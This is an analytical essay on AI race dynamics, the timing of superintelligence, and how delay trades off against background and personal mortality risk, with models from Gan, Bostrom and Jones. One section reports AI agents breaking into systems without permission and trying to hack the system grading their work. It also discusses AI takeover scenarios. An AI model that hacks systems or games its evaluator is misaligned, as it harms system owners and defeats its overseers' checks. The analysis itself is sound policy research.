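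In Currie's second model, teams also choose how much to spend on safety. The leader can discourage the follower by building faster or by making its own AI safer, because the follower minds losing less if the winner's AI is safer. This suggests that a careful developer could also give rivals less reason to fear its victory.

Companies also race for profit, which the race test leaves out. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies that compete for a commercial prize and would all be ruined by the same catastrophe. In the main scenario, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that beats the top experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they could choose one speed for all three, they would take 69 months and face a 6% chance.

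The difference comes from how each company weighs a month's delay. Acting together, the three would accept the delay if it reduced their cumulative risk by 0.25 percentage points. Cumulative risk is the sum of the monthly risks, so it can exceed 100%. A racing company would require a reduction of 8.3 points, 33 times as much, because it counts only a third of the danger it creates and the delay would put it behind its rivals.

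These numbers are illustrative, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario and sets the strength of the contest so that companies race at the assumed speed. The model therefore can't show that real companies would race so hard, but it does show why safety spending may achieve less than its supporters expect. In the model, when all three companies devote 25% of their computing power to safety instead of 5%, they also race faster, and the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 54%.

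### Does a greater danger stop the race?

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that companies and governments would keep racing no matter how great they thought the danger was. A catastrophe would ruin both competitors whoever caused it, so each faces the same loss from a catastrophe whether it deploys first or lets its rival do so. The choice therefore depends only on the advantage of being first.

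Tan's race test assumes that one player's restraint doesn't lower the accident risk. This is plausible if the rival is about to deploy an equally dangerous system anyway, but much less so earlier on, when a developer that slows down may also relieve the pressure on others. Tan contrasts this result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint can last if the harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first.

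*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for two states that can either pause or accept a 15% risk of catastrophe. If they consider losing control much worse than losing the race, both pause. If they don't, and neither is far ahead, both race. In between, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do so. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard races on because it sees a chance to overtake. A pause is easier to agree on when the winner would gain a smaller advantage.

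Lack of trust may be the main obstacle to a pause today. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models two firms that can each stop permanently. When the danger is high relative to the profits, each firm prefers to stop if the other does. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. But if news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster strikes, and if they trust each other too little, they certainly will.

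This result differs from the finding that information makes races more dangerous because the two models cover different kinds of information. Knowing that a rival is close behind gives a team a reason to cut safety, while knowing that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can instead slow down and speed up again, and restraint is harder to sustain when they can hide what they have built. An agreement to slow down would therefore need inspectors who can check what companies are doing internally.

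### How bad would it be to lose?

The strongest arguments for racing concern what would happen if a rival won. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and could let a dictatorship make its power permanent. In the race test, his argument implies a high risk of unwelcome use if China wins.

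Aschenbrenner also claims that a comfortable lead makes accidents less likely, because the leader can use part of it to work on safety at the most dangerous moment. A close race would leave no time for that. If he is right, getting ahead lowers both risks and there is no dilemma. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Currie support his claim that a large lead helps. But a developer may have to go faster to build that lead, and must then be willing to use it for safety, which Gan's companies have a commercial reason not to do.

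A country can also extend its lead by slowing its rival. Anthropic wants the United States to tighten controls on Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips, stop those laboratories from copying the best American models, and secure a commanding lead by 2028. Better protection against theft would have a similar effect. These measures raise the careful side's chance of winning without taking time from its safety work, so they pass the race test more easily than speeding up does. They may still increase enmity or push the rival to take less care over safety.

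Amodei now wants the leading companies to slow down. Leavy (2026) objects in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that this would help China. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, makes the same objection to a halt by the United States alone.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but doubts that a lead in AI would bring domination. Bauschard argues that a small advantage in AI models doesn't obviously outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and other sources of national power. If AI did become powerful enough to outweigh them, Bauschard asks why the United States would still control it. Someone who expects AGI to be that powerful should probably raise their estimates of both domination and loss of control in the test, which may leave the case for racing no stronger.

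History is only weak evidence of how a winner would treat the loser. Currie points out that the United States defeated and occupied Japan, yet by 1980 Japan's income per person was about 77% of America's. But that is one case with a democratic winner, and we can infer little from it about how an authoritarian state with superintelligence would act.

### Is there a race, and can anyone win it?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang dispute how much racing would raise the chance of winning. They expect that if a state saw a rival close to dominating the world with AI, it would sabotage the rival's project with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. The standoff could discourage both sides from racing, but only if each can see what the other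 is building. Sabotage could also start a war.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a related argument against racing in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). The main reason to race is the belief that superintelligence would give its owner decisive power. But a rival who believes this has a reason to attack before it loses the race, and a winner with that much power might escape its own country's democratic checks. Racing would also make loss of control more likely. According to Roussel and colleagues, Katzke and Futerman see this as a problem of trust in which restraint is the only sound strategy.

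The risk of war is a third factor in the race test. Suppose, in the original example, that racing raises the careful developer's chance of winning to only 55% because of the threat of sabotage, and also creates a 2% risk of a catastrophic war. The limit on the accident risk then falls to 9.7%. Since the accident risk is already 10% without racing, racing would be harmful even if it caused no extra accidents.

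In *Are you really in a race?* (2022), the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield questions whether people who think they are in a race really are. His first example is the physicist Leo Szilard and other scientists who urged the United States to build an atomic bomb before Nazi Germany did. Germany decided in 1942 not to make an all-out attempt. When this became clear late in the war, almost all the scientists carried on, and only Joseph Rotblat left the project on grounds of conscience. Belfield's other example is Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on nuclear strategy when American officials feared that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. Satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only four of these missiles.

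A mistake like this makes the careful developer underestimate its chance of winning without a race. If that chance is really 90% rather than 50%, and racing lifts it to 95%, the accident risk can rise only from 10% to 11.3% before racing does harm. There is more evidence of a race today, since competing companies release new models every few months, so Belfield's warning probably applies better to beliefs about how close the rivals are and what they would do with AGI. Szilard had good reason to fear a Nazi bomb, but he overestimated the German programme's progress.

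### What the evidence from 2026 adds

The clearest new evidence on accidents comes from AI agents that broke into computer systems without permission. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody had asked for the attack and that the agents also tried to hack the system grading their work. Anthropic, Meta and Google have disclosed break-ins by their own models, and Amodei describes the incidents elsewhere in the industry as less severe.

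None of this came close to an existential catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even that would be far less severe than the death of a tenth of humanity.

The incidents can still change a decision. Suppose a developer thinks the accident risk with racing is equally likely to be 5% or 20%. The average is 12.5%, so on the original example's numbers the developer should race. If break-ins like these are three times as likely in a world where the risk is 20%, the average rises to about 16%, just above the limit for racing. The factor of three is invented, and people will disagree about it. Companies that stress safety had these incidents too, which gives some reason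 to doubt that any one company is much less accident-prone than its rivals.

Evidence of misuse is harder to apply to the race test. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool to attack about thirty organisations, and that a few attacks succeeded. This shows that a hostile state will use AI to do harm when it can. But the hackers were using another country's product, and the test is about what a winner would do with AGI it controlled. The case also shows that customers or thieves could still misuse a careful developer's AI if that developer won the race. How a government treats its citizens and neighbours is probably better evidence of what it would do with AGI than how its hackers use AI tools.

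The research group Epoch AI estimated around the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. This is at best a rough guide to how far the leading developers are ahead of their rivals, because companies may have much stronger systems than the ones they release, and because the leading American companies are closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors.

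A lead of that size may be too short for getting ahead and then slowing down. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two for safety work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. A country seven months ahead could use up its whole lead and still fall short. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, but also says that his company's strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He admits a tension, because a company at the front has more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field. To get the year or two he wants without giving up the lead, the United States would need its rivals to slow down too.

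## Would delaying superintelligence raise or lower total existential risk?

Suppose rivals agreed to slow down, and humanity could choose together when to launch superintelligence. A delay would lower total risk only if the extra safety research cut the risk from the transition to it by more than engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers added during the wait.

### The timing condition

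Let b be the background risk, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from anything other than the launch. Let p(T) be the launch risk, the chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe if people launch it after T years. If a successful launch ends the background risk, then

chance of a good outcome = e^(−bT) × (1 − p(T)).

The first factor is the chance of getting through the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch goes well. Differentiating with respect to T shows that waiting longer raises the product as long as

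−p′(T)/(1 − p(T)) > b.

Here −p′ is the rate at which the launch risk falls. The condition divides it by 1 − p because a background catastrophe deprives humanity of its future only if the launch would have gone well. The condition counts only humanity's survival and leaves out what people alive now would gain from an earlier launch. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that Binder used it in a 2021 model.

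As an invented example, suppose safety research lowers the launch risk by 5% a year in relative terms, so that p(T) is the starting risk times e^(−0.05T). People should then wait until the launch risk has fallen to b/(b + 5%). The table shows the chance of a good outcome for different waiting times.

| Years of waiting | Launch risk starts at 50%, b = 0.1% | Launch risk starts at 50%, b = 1% | Launch risk starts at 10%, b = 1% |
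|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| 10 | 69.0% | 63.0% | 85.0% |
| 22 | 81.5% | 66.9% | 77.6% |
| 65 | 91.9% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| 100 | 90.2% | 36.7% | 36.8% |

If the launch risk starts at 50%, the best wait is about 65 years when the background risk, b, is 0.1% a year, and about 22 years when b is 1%. After 22 years the launch risk is about 17%, and another year of research would remove about 0.8 percentage points of it but add about the same amount of background risk. If b is 1% and the launch risk starts at 10%, it is already below 17%, so launching at once is best.

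A wrong estimate of b can greatly reduce the benefit of waiting. People who wait 65 years because they think b is 0.1%, when it is really 1%, have a 51% chance of a good outcome, hardly better than if they had launched at once.

The best wait is longest when safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. With a starting risk of 50% and a background risk (b) of 1% a year, it is 22 years if research removes 5% of the launch risk a year and about 12 years if it removes 20%. If research removes only 1% a year, waiting isn't worth it. So someone pessimistic about safety research may have a reason to launch sooner, provided they think the background risk is high enough.

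If b never falls by other means, people should eventually launch superintelligence no matter how dangerous it is, because waiting forever makes a catastrophe certain. Binder also pointed out that b depends on whose survival is at stake. A government that fears its own destruction in a war might set b at 1% a year, when the figure for humanity as a whole should be 0.1%. In the example, that government would launch at a risk of 17%, while humanity would do better to wait until the risk fell to 2%. A safety technique that cut the launch risk from 20% to 15% could therefore do harm by persuading the government to launch.

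The condition also assumes that an aligned superintelligence would end every other risk. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider this assumption as an objection to their view that people should prepare now for many problems besides alignment. If superintelligence would remove only part of the background risk, b should include only that part, because people would face the rest whether they waited or not. For example, with a starting launch risk of 50% and a background risk of 1% a year, the best wait is 22 years if superintelligence would remove all of the background risk, and about 34 years if it would remove half.

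### Which background risks justify haste?

McAleese used published estimates to make this comparison in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). McAleese guessed that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. This is higher than Ord's 10%, which allows for a lot of future safety work, and lower than the 90% or more that McAleese thought possible without any such work. Each year of research would remove about one percentage point of risk, so solving the problem would take about 50 years.

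For the other risks, McAleese used Ord's estimates. The last column below spreads them evenly over the century.

| Other existential risks | Per century | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| All natural risks | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| Nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage and natural pandemics | 0.31% | 0.003% |
| Engineered pandemics and other new technologies, including unforeseen ones | about 8.4% | about 0.09% |

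The risks in the first two rows are far too small to justify haste. A year's delay adds about 0.003 percentage points of risk from these sources and removes a full percentage point of launch risk, about 300 times as much. If these were the only other dangers, a thousand-year delay would add only about 3% of extra risk. Even counting every full-scale nuclear war as an existential catastrophe would add only about 0.05% a year, on Ord's figures.

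New technologies make up about 96% of the non-AI risk, so the serious argument for haste is about them. Only a few states have nuclear weapons, but McAleese fears that synthetic biology could eventually allow almost anyone to cause an existential catastrophe. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it could protect people from such technologies before they arrive. If it comes last, humanity has to survive each of them and then the launch of superintelligence. But hurrying superintelligence leaves less time for safety research.

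On McAleese's numbers, even the risk from these technologies doesn't justify rushing. If the launch risk is 50% and falls by one percentage point a year, waiting lowers total risk unless the background risk is above 2% a year. That limit drops to 1% as the launch risk approaches zero. Ord's non-AI risks total about 0.09% a year, and even if the whole 8.4% from new technologies fell within one decade, it would be about 0.9% a year.

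Ord's figures may be too low for this purpose, though, because they cover a century in which superintelligence might arrive and suppress the other dangers. Other inputs can also reverse the answer. *Differential technological development* describes a simple model, based on the 2008 conference survey, in which faster AI progress could easily reduce people's exposure to the most extreme risks.

McAleese prefers that governments change the order in which technologies arrive by slowing the most dangerous ones, including advanced AI, and speeding up protective ones such as biosafety. This would give safety researchers more time without adding as much background risk, but it requires a lot of international coordination.

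Several of McAleese's inputs are out of date. The 50% was for a launch in 2022, when GPT-3 was representative of current AI, and the one point a year was a guess about a much smaller research field. The forecasts McAleese collected gave even odds of human-level AI by dates between 2040 and 2066, so many of the 50 years would have passed before anyone had to delay development. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that many people now expect AGI within a decade. On that timeline, waiting 50 years would mean enforcing a halt for most of the period.

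Current proposals are for shorter delays. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that it would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. On Ord's figures, waiting until 2040 would add only about 1.3 percentage points of background risk, even if superintelligence could otherwise arrive tomorrow. To make up for that, a launch risk of 10% would have to fall below about 8.8%, which seems a modest improvement to expect from 14 years of research. But if background risk were 1% a year, the delay would raise total risk even if it cut launch risk from 10% to zero.

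AI also changes the background risk. Rendall and colleagues discuss the danger that AI progress could help people invent biological weapons, and that automated warfare could leave leaders less time to think in a nuclear crisis. Both could happen well before superintelligence. So b depends on where development stops, and a pause is safer if it begins before AI poses these dangers.

### Can faster progress be safer?

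Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who want humanity to survive should usually welcome faster technological progress. They study progress in general rather than AI alone. In their basic model, the yearly risk depends on the level of technology that humanity has reached, so

cumulative risk = the sum, over all levels, of yearly risk × years spent at that level.

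Moving through the levels twice as fast halves the time spent at each. The table shows this for a hypothetical world that passes through three dangerous levels and then becomes safe.

| Stage | Yearly risk | Cumulative risk at 50 years per stage | Cumulative risk at 25 years per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 15% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 0.05% | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Total | | 22.5% | 11.25% |

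(With compounding, the chance of a catastrophe is about 20% at the slower speed and 11% at the faster.)

Faster progress is riskier over the first 50 years. The fast world accumulates 10% risk and the slow one 5%, because the fast world has already gone through the second stage. Aschenbrenner also concluded in an earlier paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, that acceleration raises risk initially but improves humanity's chances in the long run. Stopping permanently at the first stage would keep the yearly risk at 0.1%, but over enough centuries a catastrophe would still be practically certain.

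All this depends on the danger eventually falling towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason why it might. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and their future is worth more to them, so they will give up more consumption for safety. The yearly risk rises while people are too poor to do this and falls once they are rich enough, even if each new technology is more dangerous than the last. In their main model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the value of extra consumption falls fast enough, which requires Martin and Pindyck's η to be above 1.

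In one illustrative simulation, existential risk today is about 0.1% a year and humanity has a 65% chance of long-term survival. Jumping ten years ahead in all technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. McAleese's estimate of the benefit from a single year of safety research is larger, so even a small increase in the risk from launching superintelligence could cancel the benefit of moving faster.

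The result also requires protective technologies to speed up along with dangerous ones. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technologies accelerate, and the chance of long-term survival falls to zero. They also assume that governments respond sensibly to the danger, and they say they are not arguing against regulating risky technologies.

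For superintelligence, the most important assumption in the argument for faster progress is that the danger comes from having a technology, not from developing it. Suppose instead that each new technology brings a one-off transition risk. If the world develops technology twice as fast and the yearly risk doubles, the total risk stays the same because the period of danger is half as long. If the yearly risk more than doubles, because people have less time to take precautions at each step, the total rises. The timing condition describes a transition risk that rises with speed, since a later launch is safer. Someone can therefore accept the argument for faster progress in general and still want to delay superintelligence.

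Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in a revised version that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and may be high. They add, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that transition risk can limit this rate, but that it stays positive "as long as there is any state risk at all". This counts against stopping forever, as the timing condition does when b is constant, but it doesn't rule out a delay of ten or twenty years for one unusually dangerous technology.

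### How much safety does a year buy?

Estimates of how much a delay would reduce risk differ far more than estimates of background risk. McAleese estimates one percentage point a year. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives a hypothetical 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, which careful regulation could cut to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Gan treats this 35-point reduction as the effect of a one-year pause. For a pause to have that effect, a month of research has to remove 8.3% of all later danger.

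The AI Futures Project chose its numbers as an example, so they are not evidence that a year of research would have this effect. If research were half as productive and the risk at full speed were still 75%, the same pause would leave a risk of about 57%. That is still a reduction of 18 percentage points, far more than any plausible background risk over a year.

### How a delay can fail

Computing power can pile up during a pause. McAleese calls this a hardware overhang and worries that cheaper hardware would allow more teams to build superintelligence, including some too small to afford safety researchers. An overhang would also let the leading companies make up lost time. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and, as in Gan's model of three racing companies, full-speed development takes 18 months. If a company stopped for a year and then devoted its usual half of its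 computing power to capability research, by Gan's formulas it would finish about 11 months after resuming. The year's pause would delay completion by only about five months, and the company would go through the most dangerous period faster than it would have without the pause.

A ban on training doesn't fully prevent this. The AI Futures Project notes that companies could use a pause to generate data for later training, and their engineers would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

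Extra computing power can also make a delay more effective, if companies have to use it for safety. Gan considers a company that spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original schedule a year late. By then it has four times as much computing power, so capability research needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the company can spend the rest on safety. Even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. The company's customers lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years. To get this result, regulators would have to control how the company uses its computers both during and after the pause.

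A delay may also let less careful developers catch up. Gan cites the AI Futures Project's estimate that America's closest rival would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. After that, the rival would decide when to launch. Suppose, for example, that a delay cuts a careful developer's launch risk from 50% to 30%, but a rival with a 60% launch risk might launch first. Ignoring background risk, the delay raises total risk if the chance of the rival launching first is more than two in three. A worldwide agreement would reduce that chance, but Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, worries that enforcing one could concentrate too much power in the institutions that control AI. The agreement could then lower the risk of an accident but raise the risk of unwelcome use.

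The third danger is that a pause stops the research it is meant to make time for. Carlsmith thinks human safety researchers are too few and too slow, and hopes that AI systems will do much of the work. A ban on nearly all AI development would prevent people from building and studying those systems. Suppose that researchers can remove only half of a 50% launch risk without more advanced models (again an invented figure). With b at 1% and the removable part falling by 5% a year, the best wait shrinks from 22 years to about 14, and the launch risk after that wait is 37.5% instead of 17%.

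For this reason, the AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when AI systems are more useful for safety research and the next steps are more dangerous. But more capable systems are also more dangerous to keep running. In Gan's scenario, a year's pause at the start adds less than two percentage points of risk from the existing model. By the end of a full-speed race, pausing for a month would carry a risk of over 40%, because the company would still be running a model it couldn't control. A pause should therefore come late enough for AI to help with the research, but before it becomes a serious threat.

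## How much AI risk is worth taking for people alive today?

The timing condition leaves out the people who would die while waiting for safer AI. About 170,000 people die every day, so if superintelligence could cure disease and ageing, a twenty-year delay would deprive over a billion people of the chance of a much longer life. How much that matters depends on whose interests count. On a person-affecting view, only people who already exist count, while on an impersonal view, people who might live in the future count too, so extinction would be much worse than the deaths of everyone now alive.

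Whether a risk estimate justifies launching superintelligence can depend on whether the goal is humanity's survival or the interests of people alive today. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the launch risk is 10% and falls by 5% a year, while the background risk is 0.1% a year. Waiting about 33 years, until the launch risk is 2%, would give humanity the best chance of survival. But *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) considers only people now alive, and in its model they should launch at once if the launch risk is below about 32%, as it is here.

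Bostrom leaves the impersonal case to future work, which he says might never get done. In 2003 he argued that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

### From 40 years to 1,400

Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, who has about a 0.07% chance of dying each year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

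If an immediate launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%.

If success would extend remaining life only to 60 years, the condition is

(1 − x) × 60 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/60 = 33.3%.

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limits would be 98.6% and 66.7%.

The limits are so high partly because the calculation compares launching only with never launching. Someone who could wait a few years for a much safer launch should refuse a 97% risk even if they cared only about themselves. Bostrom told a reader that it would be highly misleading to call such a risk acceptable based on this calculation.

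### How long should people now alive wait?

Bostrom's timing model allows for waiting. Everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch (1/40) and a 0.07% chance afterwards (1/1,400). Safety research lowers the launch risk, p, at a rate of λ a year. Another year of waiting gains and loses the same amount of expected life when

λp + 0.07% = 2.5% × (1 − p).

The left side is the gain. Research removes λp of launch risk, and people live one more ordinary year, which is 0.07% of 1,400 years. The right side is the chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. Solving for p gives the risk at which people should launch:

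p = (2.5% − 0.07%)/(2.5% + λ).

The rule for people alive today is almost the same as the rule for humanity's survival, except that each person's own chance of death replaces the background existential risk. On Ord's figures, the chance of death is about 28 times as large, so people who care only about themselves and others now alive should be much less patient.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch when the risk is | Wait if it starts at 20% | At 50% | At 80% | At 95% |
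|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 93% | none | none | none | 17 years |
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 14 years | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's table has 14.3 years instead of 31. A reader who recalculated it found the mistake, and the formula confirms the correction.)

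Very slow and very fast research both favour an early launch, as they do when the goal is humanity's survival. Waiting achieves little if research is very slow, and if research is very fast, there is soon little risk left to remove.

However, the model makes short delays look worse than they are. Its 2.5% annual chance of death would mean 200 million deaths a year, but about 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the people alive. The real rate is lower because most people are fairly young, and the chance of dying rises with age. With a death rate of 0.8% and research that removes 10% of the risk a year, people should wait until the launch risk is about 6%, not 19%. The death rate will rise as people now alive grow older, but for a starting risk of 20%, the best wait is probably closer to ten years than to eight months.

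### Discounting, better lives and the worst off

Bostrom then adds further assumptions one at a time. The table shows the best wait after each.

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| Also discount future years at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
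| Also, life becomes twice as good | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Also, extra years matter less in a longer life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting favours waiting because most of the 1,400 years are so far away. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years are worth only about 33 years today, while the ordinary 40 years are worth about 18. The risk limit for launching now instead of never therefore falls from 97% to 44%.

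If life will be better after the launch, that is a reason to hurry, but only up to a point. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then at this discount rate the best wait is still about 3.6 years however good life becomes, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. If the improvement is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

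The last row accounts for caution, since few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them at once. In the last column, people who agree on every probability could still recommend anything from launching now to waiting 29 years.

The best time to launch also depends on how long a person has left to live. By Bostrom's formula, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best delay is about four months for someone with 10 years left and about 13 years for someone with 60. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and often less time to live.

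This could change if a life is largely complete at seventy. The young would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, and it would be best to wait significantly longer. Bostrom rejects this view because people who seem tired of life at eighty may really be tired of illness and loneliness. Many want to go on living even in their current condition. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

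### Moving fast, then pausing

Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it. Like the AI Futures Project, he favours pausing late, when researchers can study the real system and use it in their work.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, launch risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of the pause, 25% for the next year, 5% for five more years and 2% after that. The best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80% or more. These are the times at which he assumes research slows down, so the lengths mostly reflect his guesses about how long the productive periods last.

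The argument for speed before the pause is weaker. Suppose AGI is ten years away and research removes 5% of the risk a year until then. If the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best plan in the model is to skip all ten years, build AGI at once, and then pause for 1.3 years. But the model counts only the lost research as a harm to safety and leaves out any extra accidents that hurrying might cause, which are the main worry about a race.

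Bostrom also considers tests that indicate how dangerous a system is. They help only if developers are willing to act on the results, launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting if it keeps failing. In one scenario, such tests lengthen the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%.

A pause can also backfire. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when a pause would do more good. An exemption for national security could push AI work into the military, where there is less oversight. Countries might cheat on an agreement or accuse one another of cheating, and a temporary ban could become permanent. Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its lead to take precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. A government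 or international ban could last longer but brings more of these dangers.

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* replies that several of these worries are about failing to achieve a pause, which doesn't show that carrying on would be safer. That is a good answer to the worry about cheating, for example, but it is less convincing against the worry about bad timing, since even a pause that everyone obeyed could use up political support too early.

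### Economic growth against extinction

Bostrom's results depend mainly on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) starts instead from economic growth and asks whether people should use advanced AI at all. The paper appeared in a journal in 2024, before his model of safety spending. Jones counts people not yet born but gives less weight to later years, so his approach falls between the person-affecting and impersonal views.

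In the simpler of his two models, AI raises consumption by 10% for each year that people run it, with a 1% chance of extinction each time. Another year is worth the risk as long as

1% × value of a year of life < 10%,

where the value of a year of life is in years of consumption. For an average American it is about 6 ($250,000 divided by $40,000), so people should start. The value rises as they get richer, and they should stop when it reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on Martin and Pindyck's η, which is higher the faster extra consumption loses its value.

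| η | Years of running AI | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

When η is 1, doubling the estimated yearly risk from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to taking no risk. At 2%, people should never start, because 2% × 6 is already more than 10%.

Jones's second model has a single extinction risk, which people face when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

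| What AI brings | η just above 1 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth, and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

When η is 2 or 3, satisfaction from consumption has an upper limit that rich people are already close to, so even infinite wealth is worth little risk. Longer life is different because, as Jones puts it, lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". In his example, AI cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, and future years lose value at 1% a year. The discounted value of a life rises from 1/(1% + 1%) = 50 years to 1/(0.5% + 1%) = 67 years. That gain alone justifies an extinction risk of 1 − 50/67, or 25%, by the same calculation that Bostrom applies to a larger gain.

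When η is 2 and AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, giving the future more weight lowers the limit on acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because all later generations live longer too. But people who care that much about later generations should first ask whether a safer launch could bring the same benefits. The model leaves out that option because it compares using AI now only with never using it. Jones accepts that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall.

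The amount of risk worth taking also depends on how much a larger population adds to the total value. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* supposes that AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and finds limits from 8% to 52%, depending on the size of that contribution.

### Growth without AI, and safety during a pause

Jones's simpler model assumes that the economy doesn't grow when AI is off. Tom Houlden's 2024 Effective Altruism Forum post, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, assumes that it still grows by 2% a year, which makes the benefit of running AI smaller. With η just above 1, 10% growth from AI and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the optimal length of time to run AI falls from 37 years to 15, which lowers the total extinction risk from about 31% to 14%. The change matters much less if AI brings 30% growth.

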